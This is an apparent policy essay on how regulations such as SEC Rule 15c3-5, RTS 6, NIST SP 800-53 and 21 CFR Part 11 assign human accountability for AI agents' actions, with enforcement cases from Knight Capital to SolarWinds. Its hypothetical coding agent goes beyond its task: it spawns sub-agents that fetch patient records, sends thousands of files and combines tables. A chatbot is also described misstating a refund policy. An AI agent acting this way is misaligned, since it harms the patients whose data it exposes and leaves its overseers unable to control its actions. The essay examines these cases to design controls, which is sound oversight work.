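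Robinhood customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that customers are still responsible for all the agent's trades, including those it makes without asking. Such terms settle whether the customer or Robinhood bears a loss, but they don't release the broker whose identifier is on the order from its duties under Rule 15c3-5.

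The developer of the agent's model has no role in either arrangement. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC for its view of agentic trading, and Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes "the accountability of AI developers" as one of their concerns.

### The European rules, from first test to yearly review

The European Union regulates more of an algorithm's life cycle. Its main rules for investment firms are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. They apply when a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. An AI agent that places trades clearly meets that definition. An investment firm couldn't avoid the rules by arguing that its agent isn't a person, whereas under HIPAA a company can argue about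 whether an agent is a "user".

Before releasing an algorithm, the firm must test it outside the live market to make sure that it doesn't behave in unintended ways and that it works under stressed conditions. A person designated by senior management must authorize the release and every substantial update. The firm must also set limits in advance, including on the value of orders and the number of markets the algorithm can reach.

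The firm has to record the date and nature of each material change to the software, the person who made it and the person who approved it. The billing company's auditor wanted almost the same information about the October change. But RTS 6 is written for changes made by a person, not by a coding agent.

RTS 6 also requires a trading system to switch off after an algorithm has applied its strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders at once, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". To cancel orders selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each one. Attribution is therefore useful during the emergency itself, because a firm that can't tell which algorithm is malfunctioning may have to stop them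 all.

Canceling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. Similarly, the billing company could stop its agent partway through the night, but it couldn't recall patient records the agent had already sent to a vendor.

The firm needs enough staff with the technical knowledge to manage its algorithms. Its compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and must either have access to the kill function or be in direct contact with someone who does. Few employees could explain why an agent running on a rented AI model made a particular trade, so a general understanding could reasonably mean knowing what the agent can read, which tools it can use and how it performed in tests.

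Under Article 9, the European Commission requires the firm to assess its trading systems and algorithms each year and issue a validation report. Internal audit checks the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, has a template for the assessment that goes through the regulation article by article. The assessment includes algorithms bought from outside suppliers.

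Some of the tests suit ordinary software better than agents. In the yearly stress test, a firm runs its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. This can show whether a program copes with higher volumes, but an agent is more likely to fail on an unusual input than on many familiar ones.

RTS 6 also doesn't specify whether a new version of a rented model is a substantial update. The natural reading is that it counts as one if it could change how the agent trades. But if the vendor installs it without notice, the designated person has no chance to authorize it. The firm would need a contract that lets it keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

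### Reasonable steps in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. It also has a senior managers regime, which covers the whole of a financial firm's business. The regime began with banks in 2016 and was extended to most other financial firms in 2019. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can fine the manager, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

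A manager can therefore be at fault without having known about the problem. A manager who never asked which agents the department was running would have trouble arguing that this was reasonable. The regime also covers some less senior staff, including those who approve the release of a trading algorithm or a material change to it. Their firm must certify every year that they are fit for the job.

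Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to delegate only to "an appropriate person" and to oversee the work effectively. An AI agent isn't a person, so a manager who gives it a task probably keeps the responsibility or passes it to the employee who runs the agent.

The FCA announced in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. In January 2026 it opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance, including through agents that act for consumers. That same month Parliament's Treasury Committee, which wanted quicker answers, asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the assurance it expects from senior managers when a firm's AI causes harm. Managers need this guidance because firms have had little time to work out what reasonable supervision of an agent involves.

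### Could a code change or a patient record have a limit?

Limits on orders work well because software can calculate the exposure before the order goes out, and because one $6,000 loss is about as bad as another. Limits on access to patient records have only some of these advantages. If the billing company had capped its coding agent at 50 complete files per task, the overnight test would have stopped at 50 files instead of 10,000. HIPAA doesn't set a cap, but a company can choose one when it decides what access is necessary.

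A cap on files is much less useful against the misuse of a single record. Disclosing one file can do serious harm if it contains a psychiatrist's notes or belongs to someone famous, and the company can't undo the disclosure by paying money back. The company would still have to restrict which patients' records and which fields the agent can see.

Code is harder to limit, because the size of a change is a poor guide to the damage it could do. One altered line could put $6 million of revenue in the wrong year, while renaming variables across 1,000 lines might have no effect. A company can instead limit the change's effects, much as RTS 6 limits what a newly released algorithm may trade.

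Suppose the rewritten billing program ran at first for a single hospital with 2% of part-payments. Only $800,000 of the $40 million the program handles each quarter would be exposed to the error, well below the auditor's $5 million materiality threshold. The ledger could also hold any posting above a fixed amount that moved revenue between financial years. Neither measure would help much if the new code let an attacker into the system, since one hospital's installation might expose everyone's data.

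The European limit on repetition would be easier to copy. The billing company could suspend the coding agent's permission to deploy after every ten changes, until a named person renewed it. Each renewal would cover ten changes, whereas one blanket approval under the card standard might cover 2,000 in a year. The person renewing the permission would still need to look at what the agent had done.

### Answering for an agent that someone else designed

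The four sets of rules make different people responsible for different things, and they are affected differently when a firm rents its AI model.

| Rule | Named person | Responsible for | With a rented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Chief executive | Certifying the controls on orders | Little changes, because the controls are separate from the model |
| FINRA registration | Main designer or day-to-day supervisor | The strategy and its implementation | The model's designer is out of reach, so the supervisor matters most |
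| RTS 6 | Person designated by senior management | Authorizing release and substantial updates | This person depends on tests and on notice from the vendor |
| UK senior managers regime | Manager of the area | Reasonable steps to prevent a breach | The steps include overseeing the vendor |

A person can fairly be held responsible for an agent that someone else designed if the duty covers their own decisions, such as where to use the agent, what it can access and when to stop it. Managers are already responsible for employees in this way, but a person responsible for an agent has to rely more on testing it and limiting what it can do.

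The UK has already applied this kind of responsibility to a supplier's software. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 over a failed computer migration in 2018 at TSB, where he was chief information officer. A sister company of TSB was responsible for building and running the new platform, but the regulator found that Abarca hadn't done enough to make sure it was ready. The case involved conventional software and a single planned launch, whereas a manager responsible for an AI agent might have to judge whether it is ready after every model update.

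A test of reasonable steps can also leave nobody personally at fault. If the manager tested the agent, set sensible limits and watched its work, but it still caused harm in a way nobody had foreseen, the FCA would have no case against the manager. That seems fair to the manager, but the firm must remain liable, or the person harmed may have nobody to claim against.

At the billing company, the head of billing systems would be a better named person than the engineer if the head can refuse a model update and cut off the agent's login. The engineer started the coding agent but may have no say over which model it runs on or whether the company keeps using it.

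## Federal security controls and drug-record rules: programs that act for a person

US federal agencies follow security rules that treat a program as an extension of the person it acts for. The rules come from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue known as SP 800-53. Agencies must apply it to their own systems, and FedRAMP applies it to the cloud services they buy. If the billing company sold its service to a federal veterans' hospital, the catalogue would probably cover its coding agent too.

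Many of the controls have blanks. One control restricts access to security functions but leaves each organization to list them, and FedRAMP's *Access Control* fills the blank with "all functions not publicly accessible". Two organizations can therefore follow the same control and supervise their agents quite differently.

The catalogue describes software at work as a process "acting on behalf of" a user. Its glossary counts both the process and the individual it acts for as users, so a company would find it harder than under HIPAA to argue that an agent isn't a user. A note to one control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Non-privileged Access for Nonsecurity Functions*, assumes that a change of role alters the permissions of both the person and the process.

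This works well for a text editor, which saves the file its user tells it to save. It also means that someone is responsible for every such program. But a coding agent that inherits all of the engineer's permissions can do many things she never asked for.

### Four controls and the coding agent

NIST classifies systems as low, moderate or high impact, based on how much harm a failure could cause, and sets a baseline of controls for each level. The four controls that matter most for agents are not all in the same baselines.

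| Control | Core requirement | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | List the duties that individuals must not combine, and set access rights to match | Moderate and high |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow users, and processes acting for them, only the access their tasks need | Moderate and high |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, took certain actions | High only |
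| IA-9, service identification | Identify and authenticate chosen services and applications before they communicate | None |

AC-5 refers to the duties of individuals. If the coding agent and the reviewing agent both act on behalf of the engineer who started them, then in effect one individual wrote and approved the change. This reading isn't explicit in the catalogue, but it follows naturally from the wording, and it gives a better answer than the card standard's rule on automated code review. An assessor would only need to know that the two agents work for the same person, not whether they share a model.

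The company could avoid that result by giving the reviewing agent a service account and arguing that the agent acts for the company as a whole. An assessor should then ask who can change the agent's instructions, because the duties are not really separated if the engineer can.

AC-6 limits access to what is necessary for "assigned organizational tasks", according to STIG Viewer's online copy of the control, *Least Privilege*. An agent sent to fix part-payments should therefore have less access than the engineer, as with role-based access under HIPAA. The control's discussion suggests creating extra accounts where least privilege requires them, which is a fair argument for giving the agent its own. A related control requires administrators to use an ordinary account for ordinary work. An engineer who starts a coding agent from her administrator account would probably violate that control.

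Booth and colleagues asked the public how to set least privilege when a company deploys an agent whose actions it can't fully predict. They also asked what happens when an agent combines data. Suppose the engineer is allowed to see a table of payments by patient number and another that matches numbers to names. An agent that joins the two produces a list of who is paying for psychiatric care, which perhaps nobody meant her to have, even though she had access to both tables.

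AU-10, the non-repudiation control, exists to stop people from denying what they did. Delegated access weakens it because the engineer can blame her agent for a change she made herself, and the company can blame her for a change the agent made. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that agents running commands with a user's authorization undermine non-repudiation. A separate cryptographic key for the agent would prove that the agent acted, but the company would still need evidence that the engineer had started it for this task. In comments to NIST, the security vendor Pindrop proposed recording this in a "delegation provenance chain" that links a human's authorization to the agent's later actions.

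IA-9 comes closest to requiring an identity for each agent, since an agent is an application that communicates with other systems. It is in none of the baselines, so an organization has to choose to adopt it and decide which applications it covers. Contractors that hold sensitive government information face a related check. myctrl.tools' *Limit System Access Assessment [b]* reproduces the assessor's objective that "processes acting on behalf of authorized users are identified". A contractor that can't list its agents would have trouble meeting this objective, though a list falls well short of a separate login for each agent.

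### When one agent starts another

Suppose the engineer starts the coding agent, which starts a second agent to test the change. The testing agent needs realistic data, so it starts a third agent to fetch patient records. On whose behalf does the third agent act?

The catalogue's phrase points to the engineer, since she is the only person in the chain. But she asked for a fix to part-payments and may not know that the third agent exists. The other candidate is the testing agent, which sought the data but can't be held accountable. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, from a trade site on machine identities, explains that login standards can support one actor acting for another, but accountability and the limits of authority can fragment with three agents in a row.

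A login token can at least carry all the names. The `act` field, which names the agent acting for a person, can hold earlier actors inside it:

```
"sub": "engineer"
"act": { "sub": "record-fetcher",
         "act": { "sub": "testing-agent",
                  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" } } }
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent making the request, and the ones nested inside it identify its predecessors. A reviewer can later read inward to trace the chain back to the agent the engineer started. When deciding whether to grant access, however, the receiving system is required by OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the internet standard that defines the field, to consider the person and the current actor and treat the earlier names as information only. If the record-fetcher is allowed to read patient files, the system grants it access, even though the coding agent that began the chain was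 not allowed to read them.

A safer rule would let authority shrink at each step but never grow. The third agent could then do only what the engineer, the coding agent and the testing agent were all allowed to do. NIST's post mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens that works toward this by passing the context of an authorization along the chain. A reader commented under the post that even this might not be enough, because a company can lose track of whether the work matches what somebody originally approved even when every identity is known and each authorization is valid.

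That objection seems right, and better tokens won't remove it. The token can show that the record-fetcher had permission, but not that opening the files was a sensible way to test a billing change. The company can avoid some of the trouble by forbidding its agents to start others that have access to patient data unless a person agrees, which is a crude rule but one an assessor could check.

### What NIST has finished

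Very little of NIST's work on agents is final. The catalogue is final, and NIST last updated it in August 2025, when release 5.2.0 added three controls and enhancements and revised one. None of those was among the four above. In September, NIST (2026) also finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. They should help companies whose agents carry tokens from system to system, but protecting a token doesn't determine who is responsible for its use.

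NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI mainly through a set of control overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified selection of controls with extra guidance for a particular use. NIST proposed five in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. According to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the only draft so far is an annotated outline from January 2026 for predictive AI, which produces forecasts or classifications. The two agent overlays are still proposals, so an agency has to work out for itself how AC-5 applies to a pair of agents.

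The overlays' new name comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directed federal departments to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order may also explain why the PCAOB's staff plan to advise auditors on "super intelligence". The new term refers to the same systems.

Booth and colleagues' concept paper on agent identity is still a draft. It contains questions for the public and outlines a planned project's scope, the standards it might use and some possible use cases. The project would cover agents inside a company but not those from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't help a hospital whose patients send their own agents to ask about a bill. NCCoE, the NIST center that ran the consultation, has posted a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and accepts more on a rolling basis.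 The center has also promised a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratory. In October, Booth (2026) added a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, to the series that began in August, but neither blog posts nor practice guides are binding.

A third effort, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, began in February 2026 under another NIST center. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. The initiative contains no rules for companies to follow.

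### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

Commenters disagreed most clearly about whether existing identity systems can be extended to cover agents. NIST thinks they can. Its August post, which drew on the comments, describes shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad access as the same problems that security staff have fought for decades. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), from the digital-identity software company SpruceID, also argues that every agent needs a unique identifier.

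Aegis Labs (2026) disagreed in a formal response, arguing that systems designed for humans and service accounts don't extend cleanly to agents. It regards agents as a third class of actor that needs its own authorization model. Some readers of NIST's post raised similar objections. One wrote that permissions control what an agent can reach "but not what the agent does with the permission". The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), sent to a parallel inquiry into agent security, was more moderate, describing the identity layer for agents as still maturing.

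Both camps have a point, because they are mostly addressing different questions. Companies can use existing standards to show which agent acted and who started it, and those that can't show this have usually not tried. Permissions were never meant to ensure that an action is wise, even for employees. A clerk's login doesn't stop her from making a poor decision with the access she has. Companies rely on training, supervision and the threat of dismissal to prevent that, and this is where agents differ from employees. A third class of actor would be worth creating if it came with some substitute for those measures, but not if it only added a new label to the login system.

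NIST is also wary of the most popular substitute, having a human approve what the agent does. Its post compares this to a known attack in which thieves flood a user with login requests until the user accepts one. When an agent asks too often, people learn to click "allow" without reading, and their approval is then weak evidence of what they wanted. One remedy NIST mentions is an approved "flight plan", in which the person agrees to a course of action beforehand instead of confirming every step.

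### A signature that only a person can give

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished between people and programs in a 1997 regulation, 21 CFR Part 11. The regulation applies when a company keeps electronic versions of records that other FDA rules require, such as the manufacturing history of a batch of tablets. The FDA wanted electronic records to be as trustworthy as paper ones, which had ink signatures.

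Part 11 defines an electronic signature as the legally binding equivalent of an individual's handwritten one. Under section 11.100, each signature must be "unique to one individual", and the company must verify that person's identity before issuing it. Section 11.200 requires at least two components, such as a user name and a password, unless the signature relies on biometrics. Only the genuine owner may use the signature, and the company must run the system so that signing as someone else would require at least two people working together.

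Suppose a drug company's agent reviews batch records. It compares 900 entries with their permitted limits, finds that a dryer ran four degrees too warm for ten minutes, and drafts a report recommending release. Part 11 allows this if the company has validated the system and controls access to it. The agent can't sign the report, because an electronic signature under Part 11 takes the place of an individual's handwritten signature, and the agent isn't an individual.

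The agent also cannot use a person's signature. If the quality reviewer gives the agent her user name and password, someone other than their genuine owner is using them, and the agent could release every batch that night without a second person's help. Leaving a session open doesn't solve this. A person who signs several records in one sitting may use a single signature component after the first signature, but it must still be one that only she can use. Delegated access is awkward under most regimes because it makes the log less clear about who acted, but using it to sign drug records is a violation.

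The signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Stating the meaning is useful because a reviewer who signs the agent's report as its author misstates who wrote it, whereas "review" would be accurate. Other regimes could easily copy this requirement. The billing company's release system, for example, might make the approver state whether she had read the code, read a summary of it, or relied on the reviewing agent.

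Section 11.10 also requires written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions initiated under their signatures. The person who signs the agent's report is therefore accountable for it, even if she only skimmed it. Part 11 can't ensure that she reads it carefully, and a reviewer can meet the formal requirements while signing 60 reports in an hour.

The audit trail requirement suits agents less well. The trail must record the date and time of "operator entries and actions" that create, change or delete a record, without hiding what was there before. Part 11 doesn't define an operator, so a company might argue that an agent isn't one and that the trail can begin when a human first touches the draft. The wording allows that reading, but it would be a poor one because the trail is meant to preserve the record's history. In 2003 guidance, the FDA also said it would not normally enforce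 some of Part 11's specific requirements, including those on audit trails and validation, though companies still had to meet the record-keeping duties in the agency's other rules.

Those other rules also decide when someone has to sign, because Part 11 covers only how they sign. If no rule requires a signature for a step, a company can hand it to an agent without anyone signing for it. The card standard has a similar weakness when a company automates its code review.

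The FDA's manufacturing rules, in Part 211, often require one person to perform a step, such as adding an ingredient to a batch, and another to check it. If automated equipment performs the step, only one person is needed, to check that the equipment did it properly. Under the same rule, the billing company could have let its coding agent write the change but would have needed a human to check it. The comparison has limits, because checking that a scale dispensed 40 kilograms is much easier than checking 2,000 lines of code.

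### Europe's draft rule on AI in drug factories

In July 2025, the European Commission published for consultation a draft of Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's guidelines on drug manufacturing. Unlike Part 11, which depends on who signs, the draft bases its rules on the kind of model a company uses.

The draft accepts only static, deterministic models for critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model doesn't learn while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. The draft says generative AI and large language models should not be used for these tasks. Freezing the model version might help a company argue its case to a US financial auditor, but it wouldn't make these models acceptable here.

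The European draft would almost certainly exclude the batch-review agent if its report decided whether a batch went to patients. Part 11 allows the same agent as long as a person signs. The European draft is easier to enforce, because an inspector can more easily establish what kind of model a company uses than how attentively someone read a report. It is also blunter, because it would exclude a language model that had outperformed human reviewers for a year but admit a simple classifier of little use.

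For less critical tasks, the draft allows generative AI if qualified staff take responsibility for whether its outputs are fit for use. A company that tests a model less thoroughly because a human makes the final decision should also monitor that human's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. Few other regimes have this condition. It is worth copying, even by regulators who don't want to ban any type of model, because it stops companies from using a reviewer to justify weaker testing without showing that the reviewer does the job well.

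The draft also has rules for testing. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, and the people who build it should not have access to the test data. If a team is too small for that, someone who has seen the data should work with a colleague who hasn't. Restricting access in this way applies separation of duties to model testing. It would suit the billing company, where the engineer who configured the reviewing agent could easily also test it.

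### What a vendor's certificate can tell a customer

Most customers can't inspect a vendor's agents, so they rely on documents that the vendor has paid someone to produce, usually a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Neither comes from a government, but many customers require one of the two before they sign a contract.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a vendor's controls over the data it handles, whereas a SOC 1 report concerns controls that affect customers' financial statements. Every SOC 2 report covers security. The vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity", which means that the system does its work completely and accurately. Processing integrity would be the most informative category for judging an agent. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they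 worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the tests and any failures.

The customer should first read the description of the system, because a SOC 2 report, like a SOC 1 report, can't cover an agent that the vendor launched after the audit period or left out of the description. The customer should then check whether the audit covered the company that supplies the model. Vendors may exclude a supplier's controls, and the report will disclose the exclusion. A vendor with a clean report may therefore be sending patient records to a model whose operator the auditor never examined. Most reports also list controls that the customer has to perform, such as removing unused accounts. If reviewing the agent's actions is one of them, the vendor's good result depends on the customer doing that review.

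An ISO 27001 certificate contains much less. It confirms that an outside body found that the vendor's system for managing information security meets an international standard. It is valid for three years, with yearly checks, and includes no test results. A customer can ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has adopted and its reasons for omitting others. The standard's controls include separation of duties, logging and identity management. The companion guidance recommends separate approval and continuing independent oversight for non-human identities, which fits an agent well. But the vendor decides how to implement the controls, and the certificate may cover only one office or product.

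ISO 42001, a newer standard for which some vendors now hold certificates, is more relevant to AI agents than ISO 27001 because it covers how a company assesses and oversees its AI systems. Like ISO 27001, it certifies the company's management, not the behavior of any particular agent.

These documents can show that a vendor has a process for approving changes and controlling logins, but they rarely show whether anyone could trace a particular action by an agent. A customer can test this by picking ten things the agent did last month and asking the vendor to name, for each, the agent's login, the model version and the person who authorized the work.

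## Enforcement cases: when software or a shared login took the action

Authorities rarely need to trace an action that precisely to bring a case against a company. They mostly check whether the company had the required controls, and charge it if it didn't. The best-documented cases involve ordinary software and borrowed passwords, not AI agents, but they show how an authority reasons when software took the action or the wrong person's name was in the log.

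### Knight Capital's eighth server

On August 1, 2012, software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of stock orders that no customer had asked for. At the time, Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

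Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. A feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

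In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

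When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

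Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't usually read such messages. Senior staff then saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any control that could block orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them, much as a reviewer can't tell which program used a shared service account. Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

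The SEC charged Knight under Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to control the orders they send to the market. It was the first case under that rule, according to the agency (SEC (2013)). Knight paid a $12 million penalty, accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including how it deployed new code. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The order doesn't name the technician or discuss charging anyone but the firm. This is because the rule puts the duty on the broker, and Knight broke it by lacking adequate controls, not by missing a server. The SEC found that the violation began no later than July 14, 2011, more than a year before the technician's mistake. Punishing the technician would not have added the missing controls, and the defective code was just one of the risks that Knight was supposed to control.

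Knight's chief executive had signed the required certificate, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated the defective certificate as another violation by the firm. It found that the wording was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls complied. The eight senior employees who had signed supporting certificates believed this too. None of the nine had discovered that the router could run without limits. Their signatures gave little assurance because Knight's reviews had mostly checked that existing controls worked, without considering what could go wrong inside the router.

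Knight had also learned too little from an earlier accident. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could send erroneous orders. A company that only adds another prohibition to the prompt each time its agent gets something wrong would be making a similar mistake.

The case supports having every change checked, but not necessarily by a second person. The SEC wrote that "a simple double-check" could have averted the loss, and a short script that compared the code on the eight servers would have found the missing update. The billing company's reviewing agent could do this check too, if it inspected the code running on each server and not just the code it had approved.

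The SEC also called Knight's violations willful. In securities law, a violation is willful if the firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule. If a broker deliberately connected an AI agent to the market without limits, it would find it hard to avoid a finding of willfulness by arguing that it never intended the trades.

### An intern on someone else's login

HHS applies similar reasoning to passwords. In July 2016 the health department of New Haven, Connecticut, dismissed an employee but left her account open. HHS's *City Health Department failed to terminate former employee's access* (2020) describes how she returned eight days later, logged in to her old computer and copied a file on 498 people to a USB drive. The file included test results for sexually transmitted diseases. She had also given her password to an intern, who kept using it after her dismissal.

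HHS investigated the city of New Haven, not the employee or the intern. The city paid $202,400 and accepted two years of monitoring. HHS found that, among other failures, the city had not done a risk analysis, had no procedures for closing accounts and had not given users unique IDs.

The intern's position was much like that of a coding agent with delegated access, since both do their own work under someone else's name. HHS didn't suggest that the intern had a bad motive, but the shared login still counted against the city. The comparison is limited because HIPAA's definition of workforce includes trainees, so HHS didn't have to decide whether software needs its own user name.

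Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, went much longer without noticing that a leftover login was in use. Someone used the account of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012, which affected 80,000 people, according to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017). Memorial had policies on access but didn't regularly review its activity records, even though its own risk analyses repeatedly identified that problem between 2007 and 2012. It paid $5.5 million to settle the case.

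An agent that a company has forgotten to switch off could leave the same kind of trail, a familiar account used every day. A reviewer wouldn't notice anything unusual in the log without also knowing who is supposed to have access. Memorial's history also shows the danger of identifying a risk and not acting on it. If the billing company lists its agents' excessive permissions in a risk analysis but doesn't remove them, the analysis becomes evidence that the company knew about the risk.

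In the third case, HHS held BayCare, another Florida health system, responsible without publicly identifying who had used the login. A patient complained in October 2018 that a stranger had contacted her with photographs of her printed medical records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. HHS (2025) found that the login belonged to a former non-clinical staff member of a doctor's practice that had access to BayCare's records. Neither the announcement nor HHS's *Resolution Agreement* names the person who used it.

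BayCare paid $800,000. The agreement lists failures to limit access to the minimum necessary, take adequate steps to reduce risk, and review activity records regularly. None of these findings depends on who used the login. So HHS could still bring a case over the access and the missing reviews even if the billing company couldn't tell whether the engineer or her agent had opened a file.

The agreement also requires a personal attestation, which HIPAA normally doesn't. During the monitoring period, an owner or officer of BayCare must sign a statement to HHS that the new security policies are in force, and must make a reasonable inquiry into whether staff have completed their training. HHS could impose similar terms on a company that had lost track of its AI agents and require the attestation to cover each agent's permissions.

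### What the payments don't reveal

These payments are a poor guide to what an agent's misuse of records would cost. Memorial paid about $48 for each of the 115,143 people affected by all the improper access it reported, and New Haven paid about $406 for each person in the stolen file. BayCare paid $800,000 in a case that began with one patient's complaint. *From $5,000 to $800,000* (Dissent, 2025) highlights another security settlement, announced within days of BayCare's, for just $5,000.

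The payments vary partly because each side bargains. HHS's *Resolution Agreements* explains that an organization signing one accepts obligations and reports to the department, generally for three years, and may also pay a sum. BayCare admitted no violation, and HHS did not concede that BayCare had complied. An organization may settle even when the case against it is weak, because fighting it would cost more. HHS also chooses which cases to pursue to a settlement, so the published settlements can't show how often leftover logins cause harm or how often the department drops the matter.

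Penalties under PCI DSS are even harder to study, because the card networks and banks don't usually publish their reasoning. A merchant therefore has no body of published decisions to help it predict how the networks would treat an agent's unreviewed change to a payment system.

### SolarWinds and the word "accounting"

A settlement also leaves the authority's reading of the law untested in court. In June 2024 the printing and marketing company R.R. Donnelley settled with the SEC, which had argued that weak cybersecurity controls violated the legal requirement for "internal accounting controls". A month later, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected that theory in a case against the software company SolarWinds. No federal court had considered the theory before, according to *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise.

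Hackers inserted malicious code into Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing computer networks, and the company unknowingly distributed it to thousands of customers in an update. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation*, from the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes the suit as the agency's first cybersecurity case to include fraud claims and name an executive officer.

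Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to maintain accounting controls that give reasonable assurance, among other things, that people have access to assets only as management has authorized. The SEC argued that a software company's source code and network are assets, so the section covers the controls that protect them. Judge Engelmayer objected that this reading would let the SEC regulate a company's choice of padlocks for its storage sheds, and held that the section concerns financial accounting.

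The ruling matters for AI agents because the same coding agent may alter the ledger and an unrelated program on the same day. The table applies the judge's reading to four changes an agent might make.

| The agent's change | Would the accounting-controls section cover it? |
|---|---|
| Posts part-payments to the wrong ledger account | Yes, because it affects how the company records transactions |
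| Pays a supplier twice | Yes, because management didn't authorize the second payment |
| Lets every employee open patient files | Probably not, though HIPAA would apply |
| Adds a security flaw to software the company sells | Probably not, since this is close to what happened at SolarWinds |

The October change at the billing company would still be covered because it misdated revenue. But if the agent had broken the hospitals' appointment system instead, the SEC could not easily have used this section, no matter how careless the company had been.

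The SEC might have a different claim if the company had misdescribed its controls. The one claim against SolarWinds that survived was for fraud, based on a statement on its website about its security practices. If the billing company had told investors that a human approved every change its agents made, knowing this was false, the SEC could allege fraud without having to interpret "accounting" broadly, provided the statement mattered to investors.

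No appeals court reviewed Engelmayer's decision. The SEC and SolarWinds agreed in July 2025 to settle, but that November they asked the court to end the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025). The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) announces a dismissal "with prejudice", which prevents the agency from bringing the same claims again. The agency added that its decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

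Other judges could still read the section more broadly, but the case shows the risk of trying to govern AI agents by reinterpreting financial law. Although R.R. Donnelley's settlement made the SEC's theory look established, the theory failed the first time a company contested it in court. Lawmakers who want companies to control what agents do to ordinary software would do better to write that duty into law.

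### A chatbot on Air Canada's website

A customer harmed by a company's software can also bring a claim without waiting for a regulator. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the time limit, but Air Canada refused the refund.

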